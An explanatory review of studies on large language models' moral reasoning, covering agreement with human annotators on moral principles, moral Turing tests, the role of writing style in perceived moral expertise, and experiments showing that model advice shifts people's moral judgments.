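The overlap between two annotators is the number of principles they both chose, divided by the number that at least one of them chose. If one annotator picks harm and respect for the elevator door case and another picks respect and helping others, they share one principle out of three, so the overlap is 0.33. The overlap ranges from 0, when they share no principles, to 1, when they choose exactly the same ones.

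For questions with only one possible choice, the study reports how often two annotators chose the same answer. The table shows both measures for the three large commercial ("frontier") models, four smaller open models and people:

| What the annotators chose | Two people | Two frontier models | Two open models | A person and a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles for everyday wrongs (overlap) | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
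| Principles for bad excuses (overlap) | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| What is wrong or right with an excuse (same choice) | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Why someone does or doesn't deserve something (same choice) | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

The models matched nearly nine in ten verdicts, but the overlap between a model's principles and a person's was only 0.35. The overlap between two people was only slightly higher, at 0.42. Machidon and colleagues point out that a low overlap isn't necessarily an error, since a harmful act can also be dishonest and disrespectful. The frontier models stand out more for their similarity to one another, so a user who consults all three will hear less variety than one who asks three people.

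The overlap of 0.35 combines results from frontier and open models, so it doesn't describe Claude, Gemini or ChatGPT alone. Overlap also falls when one annotator lists more principles than the other. If a person picks only harm and a model picks harm, respect and justice, the overlap is 0.33, even though the model included the person's reason.

For everyday wrongs, harm was the principle that both people and the frontier models chose most often (41.3% of people's choices and 34.7% of the models' choices). The frontier models chose respect more often than people did (25.7% against 18.4%) and chose truthfulness and promise-keeping less often.

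The differences were larger for excuses. In one item, someone asks, "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" and the driver answers, "No because I stole this car." Every person and every model rejected the excuse. Two of the three people called it irrelevant, while all the models called it morally wrong. Both descriptions seem fair, because stealing a car is wrong and has nothing to do with the toll.

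The models' answers are harder to explain in another item, where someone asked whether they are supposed to walk the dog soon says no, because they walked him yesterday. All three people called this excuse irrelevant, but several models called it morally wrong. The question was about the excuse, though the models may have been condemning neglect of the dog. Across all the excuses, people most often chose "irrelevant" (37.9%), while the frontier models most often chose "morally wrong" (57.0%). When people named a principle in these cases, it was most often promise-keeping (26.9%). The models chose that far less often and favored harm, respect and justice.

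Agreement on verdicts did not reliably predict agreement on reasons. Claude and Gemini matched the human majority verdict almost equally often, but Gemini's mix of reasons was substantially further from people's than Claude's was. There were only five annotators, all from a broadly Central European background, so some of the gap may reflect their views rather than those of people in general.

### Noticing what matters

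Choosing from a list of principles is easier than noticing the morally important facts. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 evaluations. Of these, 33 required models to justify their verdicts, and 23 tested, at least indirectly, whether models could pick out and weigh the relevant facts. Only three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information, and only one gave models unfiltered information to search for moral details.

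In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) had six models and a group of lay people respond to moral cases in five steps. They listed the relevant features, weighted them, explained why each mattered, reached a conclusion and said what else they would want to know. Other people then compared two responses at a time and chose the better one for each step.

To turn these choices into scores, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that response i beats response j is

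Pr(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(βᵢ − βⱼ)))

β is a respondent's estimated skill, with lay people set at zero, so a β of 0.33 means a 58% chance of beating the lay response.

The first experiment used 12 published cases and 590 assessors. The second used 12 new cases and 586 assessors. For the new cases, the team started with unpublished stories and had GPT-4o remove morally loaded language, so that the relevant facts no longer stood out from the irrelevant ones. These are the chances of beating the lay response at identifying the relevant features:

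| Model | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | no significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | no significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | no significant difference | no significant difference |

In the first experiment, no model did significantly worse than lay people on any of the five steps. In the second, three models did significantly worse at finding the relevant features, and Claude and Gemini also did worse at weighting them. No model differed significantly from lay people at explaining why the features mattered or at reaching a conclusion. Kilov and colleagues conclude that standard tests may substantially overestimate models' moral reasoning because their cases already highlight the relevant features.

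The conclusion is plausible, but the experiments don't isolate that cause. Models may have seen the published cases in training, and the second experiment also had different writers and assessors. A better test would present each new case both with and without the relevant facts highlighted. Since the study made dozens of comparisons, DeepSeek's small disadvantage may be due to chance, though Claude's is much less likely to be.

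The second experiment also included responses from professional philosophers, who did no better than lay people on any step. Training in philosophy may add little in everyday dilemmas, or the assessors may not have recognized what it added. The lay responses were also better than typical ones, because the researchers chose the best of about five for each case, compared with the best of three for the philosophers.

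### Explanations that people prefer

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) ran versions of two tests in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*. One was a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer's answers from a person's. The other was a *comparative* moral Turing test, in which the judge decides whose moral answers are better without having to guess who wrote them.

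A representative sample of US adults, 286 after exclusions, read ten pairs of short passages about why an act was or wasn't wrong. The acts ranged from robbing someone at gunpoint to wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. GPT-4 wrote one passage in each pair and a university student wrote the other. The researchers had chosen the best student passages from a class of 68. Participants first compared the passages without knowing that a computer had written any of them.

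Participants preferred GPT-4's passages on seven of ten qualities, including virtue, fairness and trustworthiness, but not on compassion. GPT-4's lead on each quality was the number of pairs in which a participant preferred its passage minus the number in which they preferred the student's. The median lead was three pairs for intelligence, two for agreement and one for trustworthiness. Averaged over all ten qualities, it was 1.4.

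The paper reports a large effect size for this preference, r = 0.64. This r is calculated as z/√n, or 10.88/√286, and is not a correlation between two sets of ratings. It mainly reflects how consistently people preferred GPT-4, rather than how strongly. The preference was widespread but fairly modest. A lead of two pairs, for example, could mean that someone preferred GPT-4 six times and the student four times.

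After learning that a computer had written one passage in each pair, 80% of participants correctly identified that passage more than half the time. GPT-4 therefore failed the ordinary test, although it passed the comparative one.

Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times column The Ethicist. In the first study, 501 US adults rated GPT-3.5-turbo's moral explanations slightly higher than other people's. In the second, 900 people rated GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas from the column as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* describes an early version of the work.

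These ratings measure how good the advice seems to people who read it once. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that a crowd worker reading quickly may reject an answer that Appiah thought about at length. He sees no reason to trust the crowd's average judgment over Appiah's. This seems like a sound objection to calling GPT-4o a moral expert, but the ratings still help predict whose advice people will accept.

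### How much of the preference is style?

People may also prefer a model's answers because they are fluent and well organized. In Aharoni's study, GPT-4's passages averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students', although the researchers had told GPT-4 to be brief. When asked how the passages differed, 70% of participants mentioned length and 70% mentioned word choice. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the preference to style. GPT-4o also used more moral and positive language than Appiah, which The Decoder says could explain part of its higher ratings but not all.

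In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) tried to remove the difference in style by giving GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate. They used 20 dilemmas published in the column after the model's release, so GPT-4 could not have memorized Appiah's answers. The 187 participants in their first study were members of the public, business students, and a panel of academics and clergy with expertise in ethics.

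When participants rated one piece of advice at a time for usefulness, GPT-4's average was 0.11 points higher than Appiah's on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.26 to 0.48). That result would pass an equivalence test with a margin of half a point, but not a quarter of a point. When participants had to choose between the two pieces of advice, they picked GPT-4's 57% of the time. The experts picked it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them made this choice, so the result is compatible with a strong preference either way.

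With the style matched, GPT-4's advantage was small or absent, which fits the view that style accounted for much of the preference in the earlier studies. The result doesn't prove this, because the model, the dilemmas and the questions also differed from those of Dillion, Mondal and colleagues. GPT-4 also may not have fully matched Appiah's style from a single sample reply. Terwiesch told Scientific American that a persuasive writer can also persuade people that the advice is good.

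#### The 2026 moral Turing test

Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, looked at style and at people's beliefs about who wrote an answer. They collected answers to 60 scenarios from 30 people and two old models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, the latter being the model whose ratings correlated with people's at 0.95 in 2023. Another 230 people guessed whether each answer came from a person or an AI, and said whether they agreed with its verdict and justification.

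They identified the source correctly 64% of the time in the set with the older model and 71% in the set with the newer one. The table shows whose answers they agreed with more. Effect sizes are Cohen's d, the difference measured in standard deviations.

| Type of scenario | By actual source | By believed source |
|---|---|---|
| No moral stakes | People (0.58) | People (0.67) |
| Impersonal dilemma, such as diverting a trolley | No significant difference (0.19) | People (0.31) |
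| Personal dilemma, such as pushing someone off a bridge | AI (0.49) | People (0.50) |

In the personal dilemmas, participants agreed more with the AI's answers, but also with the answers they thought came from people. Garcia and colleagues interpret the second pattern as a bias against AI, but participants may instead have guessed "AI" because they disliked an answer. Meincke and colleagues provide better evidence because they controlled what participants knew. In their main experiment, with 642 participants, knowing the source reduced how often people chose GPT-4's advice over Appiah's by only about seven percentage points, from 53.7% to 46.8%.

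The quality of the reasons may also explain little of the preference for AI answers in personal dilemmas. Agreement with the verdict made up half of the agreement score. In these dilemmas, only text-davinci-003's answers had a significant advantage, and that model endorsed sacrificing someone less often than the human writers did. Participants who opposed the sacrifice would therefore have agreed with the model more often even if its justifications were no better.

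To test the effect of style, the team had GPT-3.5 make the older model's answers look more human by shortening them and adding typos. This made it harder to tell that an AI had written them, and participants no longer preferred the AI's answers in personal dilemmas. But their earlier preference for this model's answers had not been statistically significant. Length and typos didn't predict whether people agreed with an answer. The rewriting may have changed the arguments as well as the style, so the test doesn't separate their effects.

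Kilov and colleagues suggest having a model rephrase the human answers, or having people rephrase the model's. If readers still preferred the model's answers when both were equally polished, style would be a much weaker explanation for their preference.

### Advice that changes people's judgments

A few weeks after ChatGPT's release in 2022, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, tested whether its advice affects what people think is right. They asked it in various wordings whether to sacrifice one person to save five. They got answers arguing both for and against the sacrifice, and kept three of each.

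Each of 1,851 US residents read one of the six answers and then judged either the trolley problem or the footbridge dilemma. Some were told that the advice came from ChatGPT, others that it came from "a moral advisor". The analysis included only the 767 who could later say both who had advised them and what the advice was.

In both dilemmas, people who read an argument for the sacrifice were more likely to approve of it than people who read one against it. In the footbridge dilemma, most people in each group took the side of the argument they had read. Knowing that ChatGPT had written the advice made little difference. The advice may have had a somewhat weaker effect in the footbridge dilemma when people knew it came from ChatGPT, but this difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.054).

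Most participants did not realize how much the advice had affected them. When asked, 80% said they would have made the same judgment without it, but their guesses about what they would have thought still differed according to the advice they had read.

Krügel and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT "corrupts rather than improves" users' moral judgment. Their experiment shows that the advice influenced people, but not necessarily that it corrupted their judgment, since an argument can change someone's mind for good reasons. A stronger reason for concern is that chance partly determined which argument a person got. The experiment also had no group without advice, so it can't show how far either argument moved people from their original view. Because the analysis left out everyone who misremembered the advice, the advice may have a smaller effect on a typical reader.

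Later studies have found similar influence. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), participants judged the same two dilemmas and then read a model's argument for the other side. About 32% reversed their judgment in the trolley problem and 37% in the footbridge dilemma. Some might have changed their answer only because they were asked again.

Advice that consistently leans one way, such as toward inaction, could move many people in the same direction, while inconsistent advice may hardly change average opinion because it pushes users in different directions. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a consistent lean in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* by building a deontological and a utilitarian version of GPT-4o. In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed the same dilemmas with one of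 the versions and judged them again. Two weeks after that, they judged them once more without help.

The study used a method called process dissociation, which estimates deontological and utilitarian inclinations separately. It relies on two kinds of dilemmas: in one, the harmful act produces the better outcome, and in the other it doesn't. If a person rejects the act in a share p of the first kind and q of the second,

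utilitarian inclination U = q − p

deontological inclination D = p / (1 − U)

If someone rejects harm in 60% of the dilemmas where it produces the better outcome and 90% of those where it doesn't, U is 0.30 and D is 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. A high U means the outcome strongly affects the person's answers, and a high D means the person tends to reject harm even when it would produce the better outcome.

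Each version of GPT-4o raised the inclination it argued for and left the other largely unchanged. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73.

Lyu and colleagues interpret the lasting difference as a sign that people had internalized the principles. But the final test used the same 20 dilemmas, so some participants may just have remembered their earlier answers or the model's arguments. A test with new dilemmas would help to rule this out. In a second experiment, the shifts carried over to people's views on social and political policies, which is harder to explain by memory. Each version was designed to argue for one moral theory. Ordinary assistants usually give less one-sided advice, but people may consult them for years, so the size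 of these effects is a poor guide to how much ordinary assistants influence people.
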